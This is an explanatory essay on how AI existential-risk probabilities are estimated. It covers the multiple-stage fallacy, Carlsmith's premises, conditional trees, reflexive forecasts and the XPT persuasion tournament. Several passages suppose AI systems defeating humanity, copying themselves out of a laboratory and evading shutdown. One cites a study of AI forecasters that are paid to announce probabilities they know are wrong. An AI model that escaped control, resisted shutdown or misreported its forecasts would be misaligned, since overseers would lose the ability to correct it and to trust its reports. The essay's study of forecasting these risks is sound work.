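To see how much this matters, suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. Before the race, each stage seems 50% likely, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But a candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong, so his chance of passing the second is 82%. His chance of passing the third is then 89%, and for each of the last three it is about 90%. His chance of passing all six is therefore 27%, and a candidate who has passed four has an 81% chance of passing the other two.

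The same reasoning applies to AI. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite every warning, governments and companies are probably bad at controlling them, and the chance that things get worse is higher than it seems today. Yudkowsky points out that people find it hard to change their minds enough when they only imagine a surprising event.

He also says that forecasters often forget that an event can happen without one of the steps on their list, and that they avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%, so adding steps drives the answer down. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%. If the right figure for each was 98%, the answer should have been 82%.

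Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that each of his probabilities already assumed that the earlier steps had gone well. He agreed that fully imagining those successes is very hard, and that his first version had given too high a probability to "other" failures. But he defended the method because it makes people think through what has to happen. Businesses routinely use it to predict what share of visitors to a website will buy something, and he said it works much better than guessing the share directly.

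The same dispute arose over *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, which reached its 2.6% by multiplying the probabilities of five steps. It gives a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that they can then defeat humanity. Its author knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and replied that he had estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed.

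Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers that calling the estimates conditional doesn't guarantee that they are. The second and third steps show why this worry is reasonable. If ordinary training fails, alignment is probably a hard problem, so better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising the third step's probability from 30% to 60% to reflect this would double the result to 5.2%. Harms also argues that the list omits other routes to disaster, such as a single rogue system in a world where most are aligned, or people gradually losing influence as AI outcompetes them.

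One way to look for the bias is to compare people's products with their direct estimates. Kokotajlo's direct estimate was 65%, while his product was 44%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares used a shorter, three-step version of the argument. He gave the steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which makes 77%, and suspected that even this was slightly too low because of the fallacy. The superforecasters' 1% was five times the product of their medians, although multiplying medians is only approximate. But when an essayist put an adapted version of Carlsmith's steps to 42 people in 2022, their direct estimates roughly matched their products.

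Carlsmith also tried a three-step version and again got about 5%. But he chose the numbers to be consistent with his original ones, so this wasn't an independent check. A better test would randomly assign some people to estimate three steps and others to estimate six.

Splitting up an event can also make it seem too likely. In an example from Harms, someone who thinks 99% is a modest figure for humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence each year will conclude that it has a 63% chance of dying out within a hundred years. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a similar mistake with alternative causes. If ten mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe each have a 1% chance, the total is 10%, but someone who rounds each up to 5% will get 50%.

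### Steps to disaster and requirements for success

The answer also depends on which outcome the forecaster breaks into steps. If disaster needs six things to happen and each has a 65% chance given the others before it, the chance of disaster is 0.65⁶, or 7.5%. Breaking success into six steps with the same probabilities would instead give success a 7.5% chance. Someone who accepted both lists would have to explain the remaining 85%, which would be neither disaster nor success.

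Humanity escapes if any one of Carlsmith's premises is false. Soares thinks the argument should instead treat survival as needing many things to go right. Another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, similarly argued that because many companies and governments are involved, forecasters should ask whether *any* system will take over, while Carlsmith's steps encourage them to ask about a particular one. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of such a system, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Lifland wanted forecasters to estimate how likely humanity is to reach a state in which nobody could deploy a dangerous system.

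Carlsmith replied that asking about good outcomes in general would bring in too many other questions, including misuse and risks that have nothing to do with AI. He had also rewritten his argument in positive terms, estimating the chance that each premise was false. This may reduce the effect of gloomy wording, but it doesn't answer Lifland's objection, because humanity still avoids catastrophe if any one premise is false.

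Which list is better depends on whether disaster takes several failures or only one. If any one of several safeguards is enough to prevent disaster, all of them must fail for it to happen, so it makes sense to multiply their chances of failure. If any one mistake is fatal, it makes sense to multiply the chances of avoiding each mistake.

A question about wisdom naturally leads to a list of requirements. For example, governments may have to notice the danger, agree on limits, enforce them, keep the people who control AI accountable, share its benefits and correct their mistakes. If each of these has an independent 65% chance of happening, the chance of all six is about 7.5%. A person could accept both that figure and Carlsmith's 5% chance of an AI takeover, because humanity can fail at several of these tasks and still avoid a takeover. But the 7.5% would be too low if governments could be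 wise without doing everything on the list, or if success at one task makes success at the others more likely.

### Uncertainty about each step

Carlsmith gave a single number for each premise, but people are often unsure what the number should be. The 2022 essayist, who wrote for an FTX Future Fund contest, simulated the effect of this uncertainty. A computer randomly picked one of the 42 respondents' answers for each step and multiplied them together, repeating the process 5,000 times.

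The mean result was 9.6%, but more than half of the results were below 3%. About 5% were 50% or higher. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% came from the geometric mean of the odds, an average that gives very low results much more influence than the ordinary mean does. The essayist concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

The median falls below the mean because one low probability can greatly shrink a product, while no probability can exceed 100% to offset it. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%, and the mean of the product is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. But a typical draw contains three low values and three high ones, which multiply to 0.07%.

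In this example, uncertainty lowers the median but leaves the mean the same as if every step were known to be 50%. The mean is also the probability of the catastrophe. Suppose nine of ten planes are perfectly safe, the tenth is certain to crash, and a passenger boards one at random. The median risk is zero, but her chance of dying is the mean, 10%.

So if these respondents' answers represent what is known about each step, the simulation suggests that further research would more likely than not reveal a risk of catastrophe below 3%, with a small chance of revealing a very high one. That would be a good reason to do the research, but the simulation doesn't show that the probability of catastrophe is 1.6%.

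Even this claim depends on treating the steps as independent. The computer combined one person's answer to the first step with another person's answer to the second, but people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others. If an optimist gives every step 10% and a pessimist gives every step 90%, multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 53%, which average 27%. Mixing their answers at random for each step gives a mean of 1.6%. These are the same figures as in the model of Trump's nomination, where ignoring the link between stages caused the same error.

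When readers raised this problem, the essayist calculated each respondent's product separately, and the mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. Another reader asked about the effect of extreme answers. Removing the top and bottom tenth for each step raised the headline figure from 1.6% to about 7%, so a few very low answers had lowered it considerably.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A forecaster can estimate every step carefully and still be wrong because the argument that connects them has a flaw. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discussed this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their main case. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

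P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the risk is one in a million if an argument is sound and 5% if it is flawed, and there is a 1% chance that it is flawed. The total risk is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about one in 2,000. Almost all of this comes from the chance of a flaw, so making the one-in-a-million estimate more precise would hardly help.

Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute much to the reaction. It did, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons.

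The correction greatly raises very low estimates like Thorstad's. If there is a 5% chance that his reasoning is flawed, and the risk in that case is Carlsmith's 5.1%, the total is about 0.26%, more than 10,000 times his own estimate of one in five million. He may already have allowed for some mistakes when he chose his probabilities, but an estimate that low leaves very little room for them. High estimates change much less. With a 5% chance of a flaw and a 5% risk if there is one, Soares's 77% falls only to 73%.

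However, the formula requires an estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, and the forecaster can't get one from the argument. She has to guess it directly, which is what she was trying to avoid by breaking the question into steps.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute instead uses conditional trees, which arrange questions about near-term events in branches so that later questions can depend on the answers to earlier ones. This method produced the 75 questions about extinction mentioned earlier. Forecasters estimate how likely each answer is and how likely they would consider extinction if they learned that answer.

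Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5%, and two questions will resolve by 2030.

| | Chance of "yes" | Extinction risk after "yes" | Extinction risk after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an AI system copy itself out of a laboratory and evade shutdown for a month? | 10% | 23% | 3% |
| Does AI revenue exceed a given amount? | 50% | 6% | 4% |

In both rows, her two possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, average 5%, as coherence requires. One simple measure of how informative a question is would be the average squared change in her estimate. For the first question this is 0.1 × 18² + 0.9 × 2² = 36, in squared percentage points, and for the second it is 1. By this measure the first question is 36 times as informative, even though its answer will probably be "no". The measure also equals the improvement she should expect in her Brier score for extinction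 (here 0.0036 and 0.0001).

In the institute's study, eight superforecasters made conditional forecasts of this kind. On average, they found the conditional-tree questions resolving in 2030 nine times as informative as the most active AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This suggests that popular questions are a poor guide to long-term risk. But the group was small, and a question that is informative for one forecaster may not be for another, since *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that worried and sceptical people would learn most from different questions.

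Conditional trees also share a weakness with Carlsmith's method, because both require forecasters to imagine how a surprising event would change their minds. If Yudkowsky is right that people do this badly, forecasters will underestimate how informative the most surprising answers would be. With near-term questions, researchers can check for this error. Once a question resolves, they can ask the same forecasters for a new estimate and compare it with the one they said they would give.

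## Forecasting decisions that people can still change

Conditional trees can include questions about laws and treaties, but nobody has made those decisions yet, and the people who will make them may read the forecast first. Forecasters also often don't say how they assume people will respond to the danger.

### What an estimate assumes about the response

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, including one in ten from AI that doesn't share human goals. *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI* quotes his starting point, a roughly one in two chance that AI agents will outperform humans at almost every task within the century. His one in ten therefore implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe if such agents arrive, assuming they account for nearly all the AI risk. *Some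 thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that he meant his figures to show only the right order of magnitude.

These estimates allow for humanity taking the risks seriously and working hard to reduce them. Ord wrote that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compared humanity's position to Russian roulette with two bullets, one of which he expected people to remove before anyone pulled the trigger. With six chambers, removing one bullet cuts the chance of dying from one in three to one in six, so he seems to have expected humanity's efforts to halve the total risk. He didn't give a separate business-as-usual figure for AI.

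Ord's one in ten already accounts for efforts to reduce the risk, so a reader who takes it as the risk if nobody acts will underestimate how dangerous he thinks AI is. Lowering it because governments are likely to respond would count the same efforts twice.

The Delphi study of 24 AI risks asked for both kinds of estimate. One scenario assumed that organisations and governments keep up their existing practices but add no new safeguards against AI risks. The other assumed that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address them. These were the experts' average probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030:

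| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |

Saeri and colleagues note that higher estimates have more room to fall, and that they can't separate this effect from a belief that some risks are easier to reduce. But the estimate for competition started lower than the estimate for dangerous capabilities and fell by 58%, compared with 44%. This suggests that the experts thought competition was easier to restrain. The pull towards an even split may also have hidden part of the difference between the scenarios. If the experts gave the even split a quarter of the weight in both scenarios, a reported fall of 9.5 percentage points would reflect a fall of 12.7 points in what they believed.

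But we can't use these differences to judge any particular policy. Saeri and colleagues kept the scenarios brief because they feared details would anchor the answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert might have pictured safety tests, and another an international treaty. "Existing practices" is also ambiguous, because governments already have a practice of passing new laws after accidents.

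Neither scenario comes with a probability, so neither average is a forecast of what will happen. Suppose someone accepts both figures for dangerous capabilities and thinks pragmatic efforts are 60% likely, with no new safeguards as the only alternative. Her forecast should be 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 21.5%, or 15.8%. The 60% is her forecast of humanity's decisions, which the study's participants weren't asked to give.

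LEAP's scenarios are about technology instead. By 2030, AI is still only a capable assistant in the slow one and at least equals the best humans in the rapid one. The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity:

| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Without assuming any scenario, the experts put the risk by 2100 at 5%, which lies between the last two figures. Under rapid progress, the risk is five times as high for the later deadlines and more than twelve times as high for 2030.

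These figures still include guesses about how people will respond. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policymakers less time to adapt, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a tenth of humanity died. Rapid progress might also change who makes the decisions. In a rapid-progress scenario, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

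### When announcing a forecast changes the risk

A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the chance of the event it is about. People's reactions can make such a forecast wrong, but a correct public forecast is possible in principle if the forecaster takes those reactions into account. Herbert Simon reached this conclusion in 1954 for elections, where a poll can draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, reached it for social events more generally.

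Suppose a widely trusted institute announces a probability p of catastrophe, and governments do more to prevent it when p is higher, so that the true risk is 0.4 − 0.5p. If the institute says 10%, governments do little and the risk is 35%. If it says 40%, they do much more and the risk is 20%. The forecast is accurate only if the risk that remains after governments respond equals p. Solving p = 0.4 − 0.5p gives 0.4/1.5, or about 26.7%.

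The institute could also find this number by trial and error. Starting from 10%, it would revise its forecast to 35%, then 22.5%, then 28.75%, gradually approaching 26.7%. This works only if governments react mildly to the forecast. If the true risk were 0.6 − 1.5p, the correct forecast would be 24%, but an institute that started at 20% would move to 30%, then 15%, then 37.5%, getting further away each time.

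A correct forecast exists if the true risk changes gradually with the forecast. If the institute announces 0%, the true risk can't be lower than the forecast, and if it announces 100%, the true risk can't be higher. The two must therefore be equal at some forecast from 0% to 100%. Simon, like Grunberg and Modigliani, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

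If governments react suddenly to a forecast, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose they ignore any forecast below 20%, which leaves the risk at 30%, but take emergency measures at 20% or above, which cut it to 5%. Any forecast below 20% is then too low, because the risk stays at 30%, and any forecast of 20% or above is too high, because the risk falls to 5%. If governments instead stepped up their measures gradually, so that the risk fell in a straight line from 30% at a forecast of 15% to 5% at a forecast of 25%, a forecast of 19.3% would be correct.

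Economists disagree about how common such failures are. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argues that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions tend to defeat themselves. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, finds that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

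There can also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose diplomats will give up on a treaty if the institute puts the treaty's chance of success below 40%, and that chance will then be 10%. If the institute says 40% or more, they will keep working and the chance will be 70%. Forecasts of 10% and 70% would both be correct, and the institute's choice between them would affect whether the treaty succeeds.

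Rewarding accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because a forecaster can score better by announcing a probability it knows to be wrong. In the example where announcing a risk of p makes the true risk 0.4 − 0.5p, an institute paid by the Brier score would do best to announce 32.5%, although it knows that the risk would then be only 23.75%. Its expected penalty would be 0.189, compared with 0.196 for the correct forecast of 26.7%. The higher forecast makes catastrophe less likely and so easier to predict, which lowers the expected penalty by more than the error raises it. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study AI forecasters with this incentive and a training method that leads them to make forecasts that remain correct after people hear them. An institute that cared more about saving lives than about accuracy could announce 80%, which would reduce the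 risk to zero for as long as people believed the forecast.

Most estimates of p(doom) probably have much weaker effects than these. An anonymous answer among thousands in a survey changes almost nothing, while a figure from a famous scientist or an AI company might change a good deal. To find its 26.7%, the institute needs to know how governments would react, and nobody knows that. It could avoid the problem by giving conditional forecasts. For the case of sudden emergency measures, it could say "30% if governments do nothing and 5% if they take emergency measures", which is correct whatever governments decide.

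### Can people predict what they are about to choose?

The people who make the decisions face a further problem, because they would have to forecast their own choices. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that a person shouldn't assign probabilities to her own options while choosing between them, or, in Levi's slogan, that deliberation crowds out prediction.

If they are right, the restriction also covers every event whose probability depends on the choice. Suppose a president is deciding whether to sign a treaty, and thinks catastrophe has a 3% chance if she signs and a 15% chance if she doesn't. An overall chance of 9% would imply that she is 50% likely to sign, since (15 − 9)/(15 − 3) = 0.5. So if she can't have a probability for signing, she can't have an overall p(doom) either, and can give only the 3% and the 15%.

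Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, bases his argument on bets. Suppose a minister is deciding whether to block or allow the release of an AI model, and she prefers to block it. Someone offers her a ticket that pays a dollar if she does. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Her probability of blocking the release is the highest price, in dollars, that she would pay for the ticket.
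2. She controls both the purchase and the decision, so she can buy the ticket and make sure that it pays. She should accept any price up to a dollar.
3. Her probability of blocking the release is therefore 100%, and she is certain that she won't allow it.
4. Nobody can deliberate about an option that she is certain she won't take, so blocking the release is the only option she has left.
5. The same reasoning leaves every rational person with only her best options, so principles of rational choice never rule anything out.
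6. Such principles must sometimes rule something out, or there would be no point in having them.
7. The minister therefore shouldn't have a probability of blocking the release that also serves as a betting price.

Levi thinks some other kind of probability would be useless to her, because she couldn't use it to work out which option is better. He doesn't claim that having one would be contradictory.

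Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), denies that she should be willing to pay a full dollar. At that price she can't gain anything from the ticket, and she loses a dollar if she changes her mind. She would buy it only as part of a package that includes blocking the release. He compares her to a driver behind a slow vehicle, who is happy to change lanes and accelerate but shouldn't accelerate if she might stay in her lane. Levi answers that the package is a single option under her control, so there can be no doubt about whether she will carry it out. That is a fair description of his example, but the price then measures how much she likes the package rather than how likely she thinks anything is.

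For this reason, Rabinowicz accepts that people have no ordinary betting prices for their own options, but concludes that probabilities aren't always betting prices. Hájek agrees in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less so if he stood to win a million dollars for it, because he might lie awake worrying. The bet would change the probability it was meant to measure. As with extinction, the failure of bets doesn't rule out other comparisons. Hájek thinks a diner still choosing a drink can judge that she is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol.

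He also denies that people who are certain what they will do have no other options. A diner who is certain that she won't order white wine can still order it. Even if the minister is certain that she will choose rationally, she may not yet know which choice is rational, and until she works that out she can give each option a probability.

Spohn's simpler argument is that a person making a decision compares how good the results of each option would be. Her probability of choosing an option plays no part in the comparison, and we can't infer it from what she chooses, so he sees no sense in saying she has one. Rabinowicz replies that such probabilities could help her decide what to think about. If the minister is very unlikely to nationalise the AI company, she needn't spend a week studying how to do it. Hájek adds that they can exist even if they play no part in the decision, and that some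 theories do give them a part. For example, the philosopher Brian Skyrms describes deliberation as a process in which a person's probability of choosing an option rises as the option comes to look better, until she is practically certain to choose it.

The decision theorist James Joyce agrees with Spohn and Levi that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But he thinks a person needs beliefs about her own decisions to understand how those decisions cause her actions. These beliefs are self-fulfilling. When the minister becomes sure that she will block the release, her certainty makes it true, so she doesn't have to base her belief on how she has decided in the past.

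Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that Joyce's disagreement with Levi is mostly about words. Levi's side would use "intention" for what Joyce calls a belief about one's own decision. Both sides accept that the minister can set aside evidence about what she is likely to do while she is deciding. Both also accept that she can predict other people's choices and her own later ones. So she can still ask how likely she is to enforce a ban next year, which she needs to know before she announces one.

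A prediction rests on evidence about what will happen, while a decision rests on reasons for acting. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates the difference with a volunteer who lets neuroscientists implant a chip that controls her behaviour. They tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them, so she can predict the walk without having decided to take it.

### From one person to humanity

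Most people who estimate p(doom) aren't in the minister's position. When a researcher says "we will probably get this wrong", most of the "we" are other people, and even Levi would accept that she can predict what they will do. Hájek considers Levi's thesis especially implausible for groups. The thesis is appealing partly because of the idea that nobody can see herself as making a decision and predict that decision at the same time, but a group has no inner point of view.

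Individuals can still influence the outcome, so the size of their influence matters. Suppose nine commissioners will vote on whether to license a powerful AI system, and one of them refuses to assign a probability to her own vote. She thinks each of the other eight is 50% likely to vote yes, independently of the rest. The licence needs five votes, so it has a 64% chance of passing if she votes yes and 36% if she votes no. She can say only that the chance is between those figures. With 101 commissioners, the range would shrink to between 46% and 54%. For an ordinary citizen, who has a tiny influence on humanity's decisions about AI, the range would be too narrow to notice.

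A forecast by a president or the head of a leading AI company depends much more on the forecaster's own choices than most people's forecasts do. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% must include some assumption about what Anthropic will do, and he has more control over that than almost anyone. A separate probability for each policy that Anthropic might adopt would be more informative.

The range can also be wide for people with little direct influence if they expect others to reason as they do. A commissioner who thinks her colleagues will weigh the arguments as she does can't predict their votes independently of her own. Hájek gives the example of a person whose twin always makes the same choice. If the person can't have a probability for her own choice, she can't have one for her twin's either.

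Predictions about "us" are most misleading when people use them as reasons. Suppose the heads of three AI companies all say that humanity will race to build superintelligence anyway. Each can reasonably treat the other two companies' plans as facts to predict, and may conclude that holding back alone would achieve little. But if the three meet and can make a binding agreement, they are deciding together whether to race. Saying "we will probably race, so we should" would then be the bad reasoning that Joyce describes. This case fits Vavova's version of the thesis, that when deciding what to do, it isn't rational to take into account predictions of what you will do.

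Humanity as a whole cannot meet to decide what it will do, so it makes sense to forecast its behaviour, whereas the three companies' forecast of their own agreement may not make sense. A forecast becomes harder to interpret as more of the people who can change the outcome decide together.

### The risk given a policy and the effect of the policy

Conditional forecasts avoid some of these problems, but they are easy to misread. The probability of catastrophe if governments pass a law can be a very poor measure of the law's effect, because governments may pass it for reasons connected to the risk.

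Suppose AI has a 50% chance of being hard to control and a 50% chance of being easy to control. Governments are more likely to pass a licensing law if AI is hard to control, because they will see more accidents.

| | Chance that governments pass the law | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to control | 80% | 12% | 20% |
| AI is easy to control | 20% | 1% | 2% |

The law lowers the risk in both cases. But if a forecaster learns only that governments have passed it, she should put the probability that AI is hard to control at 80%. Her estimate of the risk is then 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 1% = 9.8%. If she learns that they haven't passed it, her estimate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%. Someone who compared these two figures would think the law nearly doubles the risk.

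To find the effect of the law, she should keep the chance that AI is hard to control at 50% and change only the law. The risk is then 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 1% = 6.5% with the law and 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11% without it, so the law lowers the risk by 4.5 percentage points.

The error can also make the law look more useful than it is. This happens if only competent governments pass the law, and those governments would have kept AI fairly safe without it.

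Ord makes a similar distinction in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk about how the risks have changed since his book. He explains that people lowered the risk from climate change by emitting less carbon than they would have under business as usual. Separately, scientists narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme warming seem less likely. Both lowered the estimated risk, but only the lower emissions changed what will happen to the climate.

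The same caution applies to LEAP's scenarios. The forecast risk is five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, but slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily cut the risk by a factor of five. AI might progress slowly because governments restrict it, investors lose interest or the technology proves harder than expected, and each of these could affect the risk in other ways. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that the scenarios "partially" identify the risk that rapid progress adds.

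An analyst who wants to know a law's effect could ask experts to suppose that a lottery decides whether it passes, so that they don't treat its passage as evidence of how dangerous AI is. Or she could ask them to fill in a table like the one above, then do the calculation herself.

### Will a government restrict a release?

LEAP's experts have also forecast a government decision directly. In the survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release by 2030, citing safety. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

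Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. They also cited powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Forecasters who expected a later restriction argued that governments have less reason to step in if companies withhold models voluntarily, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a company may release it.

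On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models suspended. Anthropic had already released both, so the Forecasting Research Institute didn't count the order as a restriction on an initial release. The institute was right to keep to its criteria, since nobody can score a forecast fairly if the question changes afterwards. But the order is still important evidence about whether governments are willing to intervene. It also fits the sceptics' argument that governments tend to act after release.

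The 50% is the probability of a restriction, which could be sensible or needless, so it doesn't measure how likely governments are to act wisely. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a company will try to release a dangerous model by 2030, and that governments would restrict a release 75% of the time if this happens and 12.5% of the time if it doesn't. The chance of a restriction is then 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%. It would also be 50% if governments restricted a release half the time whether or not a company tried to release a dangerous model. To distinguish governments that respond to danger from those that don't, the survey would have to ask how likely a restriction is in each case.

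## Why informed people give such different answers

The reviewers of Carlsmith's report had all read the same argument, but their estimates still ranged from one in five million to more than 77%. Nobody had asked them to persuade one another, though. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute paid people who disagreed about such risks to argue with one another over four months.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

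The tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, of whom 32 worked on AI and the rest on nuclear war, pandemics, climate or long-run risks in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who argued and revised their forecasts. Finally, participants read what another mixed team had written before they finalised their forecasts. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

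The recruitment notice, *participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The organisers could check forecasts for dates up to 2030 against events. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant predicted the answers of both groups. They also offered prizes for good written explanations.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median probabilities:

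| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| The same, by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| The same, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction, by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| The same, by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The extinction question also counted any fall in the human population below 5,000. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', but for extinction by 2100 it was only eight times as high.

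Estimates within each group differed far more than the two groups' medians did. In the tournament's published data, the highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Thorstad's estimate of one in five million looked extreme among Carlsmith's reviewers, but it wouldn't have been in the lowest tenth of the superforecasters' estimates. Most of the AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. So knowing that someone is a superforecaster or an AI expert helps rather little in predicting their estimate.

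### Why four months of argument changed so little

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people can't knowingly go on disagreeing if they start with the same probabilities, update them correctly and know each other's current estimates (and know that they both know them, and so on). Since the participants went on disagreeing, at least one of these conditions must have failed.

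The two sides may have hardly engaged with each other. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left fewer experts to argue their case. One participant recalled that everyone had been working for months by the time the two groups met, and that nobody was required to post anything. Another, whose teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the question by then. But the participant who first blamed fatigue thought other causes were stronger, including biases on both sides, and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

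Dropout could also have raised the experts' median. A reader of the announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more likely to accept arguments for AI risk. This is a guess, not based on any measurement of personality.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would show they were wrong. They found that people who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. These people also overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The first finding could arise without bias, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after 2030 should give ordinary forecasts for 2024. The second is harder to explain without bias,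 though people who aren't worried about AI may also assume that others agree with them.

### Different starting points

If weak engagement had been the main problem, a smaller and more intensive project should have produced more agreement. In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 11 sceptics about AI risk and 11 people who were worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote to one another and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31, and each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

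In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even the worried group's drop was only partly due to the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

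The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this only about a 1% chance, but such a finding would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. In a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

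Evidence can widen a disagreement even when both people interpret it the same way. By Bayes' rule, a person's new odds are her old odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose two people agree that an alarming discovery is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A sceptic at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, and the discovery raises her probability to about 1%. A worried person at 25% has odds of 1 to 3, which become 10 to 3, or 77%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to 76.

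The participants seem to have started from different comparisons. The sceptics began from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group thought of what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of an AI system doing something dangerous. Neither comparison is obviously right, and we have no base rate to check them against.

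Some of the difference may have nothing to do with AI. In the XPT, people who gave higher probabilities for AI disasters also tended to do so for pandemics and nuclear war. They may think society is more fragile in general, or they may simply use bigger numbers. The second explanation is plausible because the odds format lowered the public's answers so much.

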